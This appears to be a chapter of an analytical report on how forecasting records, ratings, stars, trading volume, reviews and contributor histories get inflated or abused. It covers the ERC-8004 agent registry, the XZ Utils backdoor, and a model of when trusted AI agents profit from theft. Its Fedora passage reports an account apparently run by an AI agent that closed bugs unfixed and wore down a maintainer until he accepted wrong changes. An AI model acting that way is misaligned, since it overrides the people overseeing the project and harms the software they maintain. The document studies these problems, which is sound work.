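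Questions that developers write after the fact from news reports have a similar weakness, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question in such a dataset was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers, simple programs that sort questions by their features, were right on more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that dataset.

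A model with web search can also find later information directly. The researchers searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and restricted the results to January–September 2024. One result was dated 14 January but mentioned the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. Search rankings can reveal later events even when every article is old. A search for "jan 6", restricted to the years before 2020, returned articles about American politics, although most people had no reason to connect that date with politics until the events of January 2021.

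Developers usually state a cutoff date for a model's training data, but the model may contain information about later events. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November. This answer may have been a guess, since the press was already discussing a possible visit in October.

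Corrections to old data can also distort backtests. Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer contain the original figures. Backtesting an investment strategy on the revised figures uses information that no investor had at the time.

A careful developer can publish an inflated score in good faith, and readers can't tell it apart from a deliberately inflated one.

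The researchers recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test, which rules out the question about the Queen. They treat a model's release date as a safer limit than its stated cutoff, and suggest restricting searches to sources with reliable dates. Removing articles that reveal the outcome is only a partial fix, because some slip through. It can also make the test easier, because an article that now reveals the outcome may originally have pointed the other way and could have misled a forecaster at the time.

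### Proving when a forecast existed

Forecasting events that haven't happened yet is the surest way to avoid these leaks, but then readers need proof of when the forecaster made each prediction. A date on the forecaster's own website is weak evidence because the forecaster can choose the date, or change the text without changing the date, as somebody apparently did with the page about the Nobel Prize.

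A timestamp from a third party is better. Forecasting platforms record when each forecast arrives, public archives save dated copies of web pages, and specialised services sign a statement that they received a particular file at a particular time. Readers have to trust the third party's clock and honesty. Using two unrelated services reduces the risk of relying on one that is wrong or colluding with the forecaster.

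Some forecasters have a reason to keep a prediction private until later. A trader may not want to move the market, and a bot's operator may not want rivals to copy its answers. They can publish a cryptographic hash first and the text afterwards. A hash function is a public formula that turns a text of any length into a short string, which is 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one comma in the text produces a completely different string. With a secure hash function, nobody has a practical way to find another text with the same hash. The procedure is as follows:

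1. The forecaster writes down their name, the question, the rule for settling it and their probability.
2. They add a long random string. Without it, anyone who guessed the wording could hash the text with every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which of the 101 results matched.
3. They compute the hash and publish it somewhere that a third party will record the date.
4. After the event, they publish the text and the random string.
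5. Readers compute the hash themselves. If it matches the earlier one, the forecaster hasn't changed the text since that date.

The name stops a rival from publishing a copy of the hash and later claiming the forecast as their own.

Sealing the probabilities would address one of Yudkowsky's reasons for not naming years. He worried that thinking about when advanced AI might arrive was bad for people's mental health, and sealed numbers wouldn't upset people because they couldn't read them. Sealing wouldn't address his fear that his probabilities would be worse than his intuitions.

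Developers can seal a model in the same way, by publishing the finished model's hash before the events and running the model afterwards. Readers can then check that nobody has trained it further in the meantime. This prevents outcomes from leaking into the model through training, but the developers still have to control what it can search and how they choose the questions.

### One sealed forecast in a thousand

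A matching hash doesn't show how many other forecasts the same person sealed, so the previous section's 1,024-account scheme works here without any accounts. Someone can seal a set of predictions for each of the 1,024 ways ten yes-or-no events can turn out, publish the hashes in scattered places, and later open the set that came true. Its timestamp is genuine and its hash matches, and nobody could have seen beforehand that the sets contradicted each other. An ordinary computer can produce the hashes in less than a second.

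A complete public list of one operator's sealed forecasts closes this gap. The operator numbers the entries and includes the previous entry's hash in each one, so nobody can remove or alter an entry without changing every later hash. Other people keep copies, which stops the operator from replacing the whole list. Each entry shows its question and opening date and hides only the probability. Readers can then see at once if the operator has sealed two forecasts on the same question, and can decide in advance to count only the first.

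The list also needs a rule for forecasts that the operator never opens. ForecastBench fills in missing answers with 50%, which works because entrants have to decide whether to answer before they know the outcome. With sealed forecasts, the operator decides which ones to open after the outcome is known. Suppose an operator forecasts coin tosses at 0% or 100%, opens the half that turn out right and leaves the rest sealed. If each unopened forecast counts as 50%, the average Brier score is 0.125, half the 0.25 of an honest forecaster who says 50% every time. If each unopened forecast gets the worst possible score, 1, the average is 0.5, the same as if the operator had opened everything, so hiding failures gains nothing.

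The list is complete only if the operator keeps no other lists under different names. The host therefore has to verify every operator's identity before the first forecast, not just the winners' afterwards.

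## Ratings and endorsements from the operator's own accounts

A forecast can eventually be checked against the outcome, but many track records consist of ratings, reviews and endorsements from other people. No later event shows whether a five-star rating was right, so its value depends on who gave it. If an operator controls the accounts that rate an agent, the record contains only the operator's opinion of their own work.

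Platforms often forbid people to rate themselves, but they can enforce this only between accounts they know are connected. Suppose an agent has a single honest rating of 60 out of 100. The platform rejects ratings from the account that owns the agent, so the operator opens nine new accounts and gives the agent 100 from each. The average rises to 96. If each account and its rating together cost one cent, the operator has spent nine cents. A ban on self-rating therefore protects readers only to the extent that new accounts are expensive or hard to get.

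### A public registry for agents

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. New accounts in its registry cost almost nothing. The standard is meant to help agents decide whether to deal with strangers without relying on a central company. It launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and a few days later on two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base.

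The standard has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and can hold a link to a file describing its services. The reputation registry records ratings. The third registry, for independent checks of agents' work, was not yet running on any of the three blockchains.

Each rating contains the address of the reviewer's wallet (a blockchain account), the agent's number, a score, and up to two labels such as "reachable" or "trust". Reviewers can also link to evidence, such as proof that they paid the agent, but the registry does not require or check this evidence. The registry rejects ratings from the agent's owner and anyone the owner has authorised to run the agent, but accepts them from every other wallet.

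Programs can ask the registry for an agent's average score. Scores have practically no upper or lower limit, so one rating can move this average anywhere. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a reviewer can bring the average to *t* by submitting

(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

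Limiting scores to 100 would prevent this, but an operator could still submit several ratings of 100. Raising the average of an agent with *n* ratings from *m* to *t* would take *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*) of them, rounded up. An agent with 20 ratings averaging 80 would need 20 more to reach 90. Most agents have far fewer than 20 ratings, and where reviewers used a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent on each blockchain needed only one rating of 100.

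Reviewers pay only the network's transaction fee. The median cost of a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base.

The standard's designers warn that anyone can inflate a plain average with Sybil accounts. They expect users to choose which reviewers to count, and other services to rate the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that no such services existed yet.

### Following the first payment

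The researchers collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. A new wallet needs some currency before it can pay a transaction fee, and the ledger shows who sent it. To find reviewers who might be working together, the researchers grouped those whose first money came from the same wallet, either directly or through a chain of other wallets. They also connected groups on different blockchains when the same address had funded reviewers on both.

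| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
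| Rated agents with no ratings once the flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The percentages for BSC describe very few reviewers: 59.2% of 76 is 45 wallets.

For agents rated by both flagged and unflagged reviewers, the researchers compared scores with and without the flagged ratings. The flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11.0 points on Ethereum, but lowered it by 9.1 points on BSC and 0.2 points on Base.

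The largest increase was among Ethereum agents with a valid file and a declared service, the ones a customer could hire. Flagged reviewers had rated 205 of the 253 such agents with any ratings. Of those 205, 61 had no other ratings, and the median inflation for the remaining 144 was 15.9 points.

### What else could link two wallets

Different people may control wallets that share a first funder. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, which may send withdrawals to thousands of customers from the same wallet. Two strangers who use that exchange would then have the same first funder. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts, which are programs that can hold and send money, but an exchange's withdrawal wallet is usually an ordinary wallet. A company that paid its new users' first fees would link them in the same way.

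*A Game of NFTs* (2022), an earlier study of fake sales of digital collectibles, used shared funders more cautiously. It first found groups of accounts that traded in closed loops, then looked for a common funder to confirm the finding. When it traced where the money went afterwards, it excluded outside accounts that belonged to exchanges.

The percentages of flagged reviewers are therefore best read as the share with a traceable financial link to another reviewer. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) calls the flagged groups "candidate coordinated campaigns", which seems about right.

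For the largest groups, the reviewers' behaviour is much stronger evidence of coordination than their funding. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. In 56 of them, the whole history followed the same pattern of eight transactions and then ten ratings. The flagging rule ignores money that comes from contracts, so it probably missed this group and can also undercount coordination.

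On BSC, 20 wallets with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the blockchain's total. Of these, 73% were exactly 70.

Even when one operator clearly controls the wallets, that operator may not be trying to deceive customers. On Base, flagged reviewers had rated 11,618 of the 11,800 rated agents that had no link to a registration file. Customers would have no description of these agents and no listed way to contact them, so promoting them would achieve little. On BSC, the flagged ratings lowered scores, which a promoter would not want. An automated service that rates every agent it finds could produce both results, and so could someone trying to make the registry look busy.

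Another possible motive is to qualify for free tokens. Cryptocurrency projects sometimes give these to early users in proportion to their past activity, so people generate activity in the hope of receiving them. Someone doing this would care how many ratings they submitted but not which agents they rated. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the patterns look more like automated seeding than independent reviews, but they do not establish the motive.

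Deliberate promotion is most plausible among the agents on Ethereum that offered a service. In one group, nine wallets with the same funder gave 90 ratings to three agents, and 89% of the scores were 100. But the 15.9-point figure could partly come from reviewers using different scales. Most "reachable" ratings on Ethereum use 1 to mean yes, while other ratings run from 0 to 100. If one reviewer gives an agent 1 for being reachable and another gives it 100 for quality, the average is 50.5. Removing the second reviewer lowers the average to 1, so the score would appear inflated by 49.5 points even though both reviewers were honest.

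Agents that had only flagged ratings are even harder to judge because they have no independent score for comparison. On Base, 3,528 of these agents declared a service. Their reputations could be entirely invented, or the ratings could come from a rating service that happens to use several wallets.

It is also unclear whether many customers relied on these scores. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median total received was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. A $0.0027 rating is cheap even compared with these small sums, but the figures don't show that ratings brought in any of the payments. The sums may grow. According to Zhang and colleagues, blockchain-based markets had registered more than 550,000 agent identities by October 2026, compared with 173,473 in the May data.

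### Stars for sale on GitHub

On GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, users can give a project a star to show appreciation or to bookmark it. Programmers consider the number of stars when choosing software, as do investors when judging start-ups. A project's owner can get fake stars without running other accounts, because merchants rent out theirs. In July 2024, seven merchants charged between $0.10 and $1.62 per star. Some users also exchange stars with one another.

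*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2026) searched 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns. The first was an account that starred one repository, did at most one other thing there on the same day, and was never active again. The second was a group of at least 50 accounts with at least ten repositories in common, each starred by 25 or more of the accounts within 30 days. Merchants who sell stars find the second pattern hard to avoid because they promise quick delivery and have a limited number of accounts.

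The search found about six million suspected stars. Some were on popular repositories whose owners had done nothing wrong, because accounts that sell stars also star those repositories to look normal. The researchers therefore kept only repositories where suspected stars made up more than 10% of the total, and where, in at least one month, there were over 50 suspected stars and they outnumbered the other stars. This left 18,617 repositories, 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars.

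By January 2025, 90% of these repositories no longer existed on GitHub, compared with 5% in a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 4%. The search also found 81% of the repositories in a malware campaign that other investigators had already identified. A deletion doesn't prove that anyone bought stars, because GitHub also removes repositories for malware or copyright violations. But the large gap suggests that most of the flagged repositories were illegitimate in some way.

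The fake stars are more clearly deceptive than most of the ERC-8004 ratings. The names of the deleted repositories often advertised pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and the researchers infer that most of them contained malware. One repository they examined looked like a blockchain application but stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it. At least 109 of its 111 stars were probably fake. Many of the flagged repositories that still existed were AI or blockchain projects whose owners may simply have wanted to look popular.

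He and colleagues compared monthly changes in fake and real stars to see whether fake stars attracted real ones. When a repository gained 10% more real stars in one month, it typically gained about 3.6% more real stars the next. A 10% increase in fake stars was typically followed by only about 0.7% more real stars the next month and 0.3% more the month after. In later months, it was associated with about 0.4% fewer real stars.

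The researchers controlled for stable differences between repositories but couldn't establish cause and effect. An owner who buys stars may also neglect the software, which would reduce later interest anyway. The result also provides little evidence about malware, because 84% of the flagged repositories were active for less than ten days. Someone distributing malware needs only a few victims in that time and can ignore the long-term effect.

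Most of the repositories also failed to reach a wider audience. Only 78 appeared in an archive of GitHub's "Trending" page, though that archive covers just five programming languages. Another 229 had published software packages, but about 70% of those packages had no other package depending on them.

### Trading in circles

On a prediction market, a high trading volume suggests that many people have put money behind the current price. An operator can raise the volume by trading between their own accounts, which is called wash trading. Polymarket has blocked wallets from trading with themselves since April 2023, but its users can open as many wallets as they like without proving who they are.

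In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) analysed every trade on Polymarket's order book from November 2022 to October 2025. Wash traders usually sell their shares quickly to free the money for another trade. Honest professional traders also sell quickly, so the researchers looked at who each wallet traded with as well.

Each wallet starts with a score between 0 and 1, which is the share of its trading in markets where it closed a position. The program then repeatedly updates the score using

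½ × starting score + ½ × average score of trading partners,

with the average weighted by volume, until the scores stop changing. A wallet that closes all its positions and trades only with similar wallets stays at 1. A professional trader who also closes every position, but whose customers hold their shares until the question is settled, ends up at about ⅔ if those customers trade only with such professionals. The program flags a trade when both wallets score above a threshold, which it sets separately for each market at between 0.8 and 0.99.

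It flagged about 24% of all shares ever traded, and 14% of wallets had more than half of their volume flagged. The weekly share of flagged trading peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, more than a year and a half after Polymarket blocked self-trading. It fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose to about 20% that October.

In one case, 200 wallets with names beginning with "MAY" traded more than 116 million shares, almost entirely with one another, and lost a total of $57.86, or about 50 cents per million shares. In another, 16 wallets passed the same 95 shares around 985 times in a day.

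The researchers stress that nobody knows for certain which trades were fake, so these figures are estimates. Their program also missed some suspicious cases, including one wallet that repeatedly sold 12,000 shares to groups of three other wallets and bought them back.

*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) reports a much lower figure, a median of 0.97% suspected wash trades across 600 markets. It looked only for wallets that traded with themselves or immediately reversed a trade with the same partner, and describes the result as a lower bound. Its figure is also a median across markets, whereas Sirolly and colleagues give a share of total volume. Fewer than 10% of the markets in their data had any flagged trades, so their median would be zero.

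Polymarket's reported volume is easier to inflate because the site counts shares but puts a dollar sign in front of the total, so a share that costs less than a cent counts as a dollar. A market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's 2024 presidential election had the fifth-largest share volume on the site, at 326.5 million shares. Traders paid only $2.6 million for those shares, and the program flagged 98.5% of the trading.

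Much of this trading was probably meant to earn rewards. Traders had long expected Polymarket to issue a token and give some of it to active users, and in October 2025 the company confirmed that it would. Polymarket also charged no trading fees during the study, so the main cost was an occasional small loss when a stranger took one side of a planned trade. But the false volume could still mislead other people, because the site ranks markets on its home page by the past day's volume and investors use volume to judge how fast the company is growing. When Fortune (2025) reported the first version of the study, co-author Yash Kanoria hoped that Polymarket would welcome a way to separate authentic trading from the rest.

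### Reviews that a model wrote

Unlike stars and trades, reviews contain text that readers can judge, and having to write it used to limit how many fake reviews one person could produce. Language models remove most of that work. ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* describes research by Yale professor Balázs Kovács that found people can't tell AI-written reviews from human ones.

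Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, ran it on about 30,000 reviews of 500 best-selling products and reported the results in *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*. Of the reviews the software identified as AI-written, 74% gave five stars, compared with 56% of the others, and 93% had Amazon's "verified purchase" badge, according to TechRadar.

Even a small error rate in the detector can distort a figure as low as 3%. If it wrongly flagged 1% of human reviews, about a third of the reviews it flagged would be human-written. Short texts like reviews are harder to classify, and detectors often do worse on text unlike their training data. The detector trained in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace* (Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach, 2026) was almost perfect on reviews like those it had seen, but did worse on another collection of texts.

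An AI-written review can also be sincere. Someone who bought a pushchair and liked it may ask a chatbot to turn a few notes into a paragraph. The higher proportion of five-star reviews could come from paid promotion, or from satisfied customers using chatbots more often than angry ones. The badge doesn't show that a review is sincere, because a seller can reimburse the reviewer for the purchase. The 3% is therefore not an estimate of how many reviews are fake, and it leaves out fake reviews that people wrote.

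The evidence on whether fake reviews work is better. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers had solicited fake reviews through private Facebook pages. These sellers raised their prices and still sold an average of 27.2% more units, while honest competitors lost sales. A seller who makes $5 per unit and sells 1,000 units a month would earn an extra $1,360 a month from that increase. Paying fifty reviewers to buy a $20 product would cost $1,000, plus any fee for the reviewers. The seller could recover the $1,000 in about three weeks.

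Shoppers have few ways besides reviews to judge a product before it arrives. In a January 2026 survey for the marketing company Omnisend, 84% of Americans said they trusted online reviews (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). Software now relies on reviews too. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* that Amazon's automatic summaries give fake reviews too much weight. The summaries pick out themes that many reviews share, and fake reviews resemble one another more than real ones do.

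### Price and effect

| Endorsement | Cost | Who relied on it | Did the inflation work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 rating | $0.0027 to $0.055 | Few paying customers so far | Raised some scores; effect on income unknown |
| GitHub star | $0.10 to $1.62 | Programmers, investors, malware victims | Brought little real attention, and only briefly |
| Polymarket trade | About $0.50 per million shares in one group | Traders, investors, people hoping for tokens | Raised reported volume; rewards unknown |
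| Amazon review | The product's price, if "verified" | Most shoppers | Sales rose by 27.2% on average |

Fake reviews cost the most per endorsement but have the clearest benefit, because they reach people who are about to spend money and can't yet examine the product. A programmer considering a repository can look at the code, the bug reports and the number of other projects that use it, which may be why bought stars had little lasting effect. Scores on ERC-8004 are nearly free to inflate, but so far they seem to influence few purchases. If agents began choosing suppliers by these scores without human review, inflating them could become much more profitable at the same cost.

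### Making ratings harder to invent

Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a median, so that one extreme rating can't dominate. As with forecasting scores, this works only while most accounts are honest, and posting 1,552 ratings, as many as the most-rated agent has, would cost about $4 on Base. A median helps much more when each additional reviewer is expensive.

They also recommend tying each rating to a payment or a completed task. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain had no such evidence. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings that claimed a payment and the same proportion of those without evidence, so an unchecked claim doesn't help readers judge a rating. The registry could confirm that the reviewer paid the agent, but an operator can pay their own agent from a second wallet and keep the money. The wallets on Polymarket did much the same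 with shares, at almost no cost. The payment has to come from someone the reader already has reason to trust, which is the idea behind ratings that follow payments through a network. Another option is to require reviewers to deposit a stake.

A third recommendation is to limit the combined influence of wallets that share a funder. This would have given the 20 BSC wallets that wrote three-quarters of the ratings the combined weight of one reviewer. But if the limit also applied when the funder was an exchange, thousands of unconnected customers could share a single vote.

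## Trust earned by real work and then abused

An operator can earn trust by doing the work properly and later use that trust to do harm. Every entry in the record is true, so a checker has no invented ratings or results to find.

Trust earned by real work and then abused is the hardest case for any definition of farming. Suppose two programmers each do two years of good work on a project and then sabotage it, with identical records and identical damage. One planned the sabotage from the start, and the other took a bribe in the last week. Only the first was farming credibility, because the second deserved people's trust until the bribe.

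### Twenty-eight months on XZ Utils

Anyone can read an open-source project's code and propose changes to it. People whose changes are good may eventually get "commit access", the right to change the code directly, which no number of easily obtained ratings could get them.

XZ Utils is an open-source set of file compression tools included in many versions of Linux. In 2021 Lasse Collin maintained it, unpaid and mostly alone. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what happened next. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin small patches, and he accepted the first in February 2022. From April, accounts named Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand the project over. Collin replied that he had health problems, that this was "an unpaid hobby project", and that Jia Tan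 might take on a bigger role. By the end of December, 14 months after sending the first patch, Jia Tan had permission to change the project's code directly.

On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan hid malicious code in the project's test files. The next day's release included an altered build script that used those files to put a backdoor into the XZ library. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads this library, so the attacker could have run any command on those machines without logging in.

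Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer, noticed that logins were using an unusually large amount of processor time, and reported the backdoor on 28 March. It had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used Linux distributions. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) dates the first malicious change to 22 January, a month earlier than Cox does, and reports no known case of anyone using the backdoor.

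Jia Tan's earlier work was real. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches by Jia Tan across several projects. After the attack, Collin had to review nearly three years of changes to XZ Utils, and confirmed that eight were malicious. Most of the others are still in the code, according to *Beneath the Mask* (2025). *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) found no known malicious content in the first contributions. Anyone who had checked Jia Tan's record in 2022 would have found useful work.

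Much of this work was easy. Przymus and Durieux classified every line that Jia Tan changed and found more documentation and translation than code. The translations covered so many languages that they suspect Jia Tan used translation software or copied from other projects. Such contributions keep an account visibly busy and attract little scrutiny. Jia Tan also took over chores from Collin, such as announcing releases, answering questions and assembling the release packages. The last of these made the attack possible, because the altered build script was in the release package but not in the public code.

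The pressure on Collin was probably staged. Cox notes that many of the complainers' email addresses had never appeared elsewhere online, even in data breaches. Nobody has proved who was behind the complaints, but they began less than six months after Jia Tan's first patch, which suggests that the attacker wanted control of the project early. If so, Jia Tan resembles the programmer who planned the sabotage, although nobody could tell that from the patches alone. Przymus and Durieux point out that an enthusiastic volunteer could have done all the same things.

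### Credit for closed work

Three months after Freund's discovery, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, warned about a method that takes much less work. According to its alert, Pursell's *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs* (2024), accounts with no real involvement in a project were commenting on its old discussions or approving changes it had accepted long before. According to Gooding's *OpenSSF Warns of Reputation Farming Leveraging Closed GitHub Issues and PRs* (2024), GitHub would list on these accounts' profiles that they had approved a change to a well-known project, without making it obvious that the approval came a year after the project had accepted the change.

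Jia Tan spent more than two years writing patches, whereas approving a closed change takes a few seconds. The record of such an approval is accurate, but it gives a false impression of what the account contributed.

The alert listed this method's use in attacks as "unknown", and Gooding reports that OpenSSF had not seen it lead directly to an attack. Some of the people behind these accounts may only have wanted to impress employers. Earlier in 2024, job seekers had flooded another project, Express.js, with worthless proposals.

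OpenSSF advised projects to report such accounts and lock old discussions. On a security mailing list, Solar Designer (2024) objected to the locking because late follow-ups are sometimes useful in the original discussion. Solar Designer also relayed a variant that locking wouldn't stop. Linux developers accept changes by email and keep only a copy of the code on GitHub. Someone opened a GitHub request for a change that its real author had emailed two hours earlier. When Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, accepted the emailed change, GitHub automatically marked the copied request as merged. A program that counts merged requests would include the copy, though anyone who knows how Linux handles changes would recognize the deception.

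### 103 requests in two weeks

In February 2026, Nolan Lawson, who maintains the PouchDB database, received an email from "Kai Gritun". The sender introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent, said that other maintainers had accepted its work, and offered to start small to prove its quality. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that the sender's GitHub account was created on 1 February and that in about two weeks it opened 103 change requests in 95 repositories, resulting in 23 commits in 22 projects. Several projects had accepted its changes but others were still considering them, so the number accepted was probably lower than 23.

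Lawson works for Socket, which called this reputation farming. The company warned that agents could now earn trust far faster than Jia Tan, who took years to build it, and that this would speed up attacks through open-source software. Socket has an interest in the warning because it sells protection against malicious software packages. Nobody showed that the agent did anything malicious. Its changes passed human review, and Socket agreed that they had improved the projects. But the company argued that trust earned this quickly can be turned into money or influence, whatever this agent's instructions were.

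The comparison with XZ Utils goes too far, however, because Kai Gritun made about one pull request per repository. Accepting one small fix from a stranger doesn't give the stranger any power over the project. Jia Tan got that power by concentrating on one project until its only maintainer depended on the help. An agent could do the same, and seven pull requests a day is far more than one small project could need. But the maintainer would still decide when to grant commit access, and Kai Gritun's record doesn't show that an agent can hurry that decision.

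It's also debatable whether this was farming. The account advertised paid help with OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI agents, and freelancers often do free work to attract customers. If the agent is as good at the paid work as its record suggests, its customers haven't been misled about its skill. But they might think Kai Gritun is a person, because the GitHub profile didn't mention that it was an AI. People tend to trust a named programmer partly because that person would find it hard to start again under a new identity.

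Przymus and Durieux suggest crediting automated changes to the tool that made them, so that people don't gain a reputation from work they didn't do. This would have reduced the credit Jia Tan got for machine translations. It would help less with Kai Gritun, because there the tool itself is building the reputation.

### An established account

An agent can also act under a name that already has some standing. In May 2026 Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance at Fedora, wrote to a contributor who appeared to be running an AI agent through their account. The account had assigned itself dozens of bug reports, closed others without fixing them, and proposed incorrect changes. When the maintainer of Fedora's installation program objected to one of these changes, the account replied with machine-written justifications until the maintainer gave in and accepted it.

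The account's owner replied that someone had stolen his login details and that he had nothing to do with it, according to It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc*. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* reports that Fedora revoked the account's group privileges. Linuxiac's *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns* adds that developers reversed the changes to the installer.

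In the message, Williamson attributes the mistake to the maintainer's exhaustion and doesn't say whether the account's history also played a part. But if the owner's explanation is right, whoever ran the agent had the benefit of that history without doing the years of work behind it. An account's track record doesn't show who is using the account today.

### When betrayal pays

Betraying customers is profitable when the one-time gain is larger than the income lost as a result. The earlier example of a $5,000 theft counted the lost months of income at full value, but people usually value money less the later it arrives.

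Suppose an account earns 100 a month, and its operator values money that arrives a month later at 99% of its present value. This 0.99 is the monthly discount factor. If the operator cheats, the account earns nothing for *n* months while the operator rebuilds its reputation, and then earns 100 a month again. The loss is

100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.99).

The loss is about 2,143 if rebuilding takes 24 months and 100 if it takes one month. Even if the operator can never rebuild, the loss is only 10,000, because income in the distant future has little present value.

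XZ Utils doesn't fit this calculation, because Jia Tan earned no income from the project. The attacker had nothing to lose except access, which was useful only for the attack. In such cases the main deterrent is the work needed to win trust.

AI agents could make that work much cheaper. If a programmer costs $5,000 a month, 28 months of contributions cost $140,000. If an agent could do the same work for $200 a month, the same 28 months would cost $5,600, and the original budget would pay for 25 contributors. According to CSO Online, investigators suspect that a state was behind the XZ attack. A state could easily afford $140,000 for secret access to so many computers. The lower price would matter more to criminals seeking smaller gains, which would never have justified paying a programmer for two years.

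### Why a better reputation can be more tempting

In practice, a better reputation brings in bigger jobs, so there is more to steal. The calculation above leaves this out by treating the gain from cheating as fixed, but Gatta and colleagues include it in their model of markets for AI agents.

The model measures how favourable an agent's record is (its level) and how much evidence supports it (its maturity) on scales from 0 to 1. Together these determine how much money customers entrust to the agent in each period. In the paper's numerical example this amount is

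√(level × maturity),

so an agent with a perfect score but a maturity of only 0.25 handles half as much money as one with a perfect score and a full record.

In each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee of 6% of the money it handles or steals 70% of that money. After a theft, it pays a reset cost of 0.05, on a scale where 1 is the most an agent can ever handle, and starts again with a level and a maturity of 0.01. The reset cost covers a new identity and the other expenses of getting back into business.

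Suppose reputations change extremely slowly and the discount factor is 0.9 per period. For an agent that handles an amount *v* in every period, honest work is worth 0.06*v* ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 0.6*v*, counting all future fees. Theft brings in 0.7*v* at once and costs 0.05, and the new identity earns about 0.005 over its lifetime. Theft is therefore worth about 0.7*v* − 0.045, which is more than the 0.6*v* from honest work when *v* is above roughly 0.45.

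An agent with a perfect score reaches that amount when its maturity is about 0.2. Below this level, it stays honest because it can't steal enough to make up for the reset cost. Above it, the agent does better by stealing, even though it will effectively never recover its reputation. An agent with a longer record therefore has a stronger reason to cheat, and a customer who chooses agents by length of record would pick it.

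If the discount factor is 0.95 instead, honest work is worth 1.2*v*. Theft then never pays, and a better reputation makes it less attractive. Leaving stakes aside, temptation grows with reputation in this simplified case when

share the agent can steal > fee ÷ (1 − discount factor).

The right-hand side is the value of all future fees on one unit of business. Gatta and colleagues suggest a discount factor closer to 1 where customers arrive more often, because the next fee comes sooner. Other things being equal, an agent that handles many small jobs should therefore be easier to keep honest than one that gets a large job twice a year.

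When the researchers solved the full model by computer, the simple formula worked well as long as each period changed the record by about 0.1%. With faster changes, the formula became less accurate, and temptation could rise with reputation in some ranges and fall in others. The researchers have not tested the model on data from real agents and leave that to future work.

They also compare making an agent that has cheated start again under a new identity with letting it keep its old identity and a worse score. If each new rating counts for 1% of the score, a single rating of zero lowers a perfect score from 1 to 0.99, and the agent keeps nearly all of its trade. In the computer solutions, theft was generally the best choice for a smaller range of reputations when agents had to start again. A marketplace that records a theft as a bad rating can therefore deter theft less effectively than one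 that makes the thief start again under a new identity.

### What a stake costs honest agents

A marketplace can also require a stake, a deposit that the agent loses if it misbehaves. In the model, the stake is a percentage of the money the agent handles. It reduces the gain from theft but makes honest work more expensive, because the agent can't use the deposit for anything else.

In one of the paper's examples, this cost is 3% of the stake per period. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the other values as before, a stake of about 8% is enough to keep even the most reputable agent honest. That stake costs honest agents about 4% of their fees.

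An agent that ignores the future compares the fee it would earn now with the money it could steal now. Deterring it takes a much larger stake, about 61%, which costs honest agents about 30% of their fees.

Stakes can also lower the quality of honest work. An agent that handles more money has to deposit a larger stake, which makes growth less profitable and gives the agent less reason to invest in a better reputation. Gatta and colleagues prove that, if agents always stay honest, a larger stake never increases their effort and can reduce it. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. Paying interest on the stake would also help, because it reduces the cost to honest agents without reducing what a cheat would lose.

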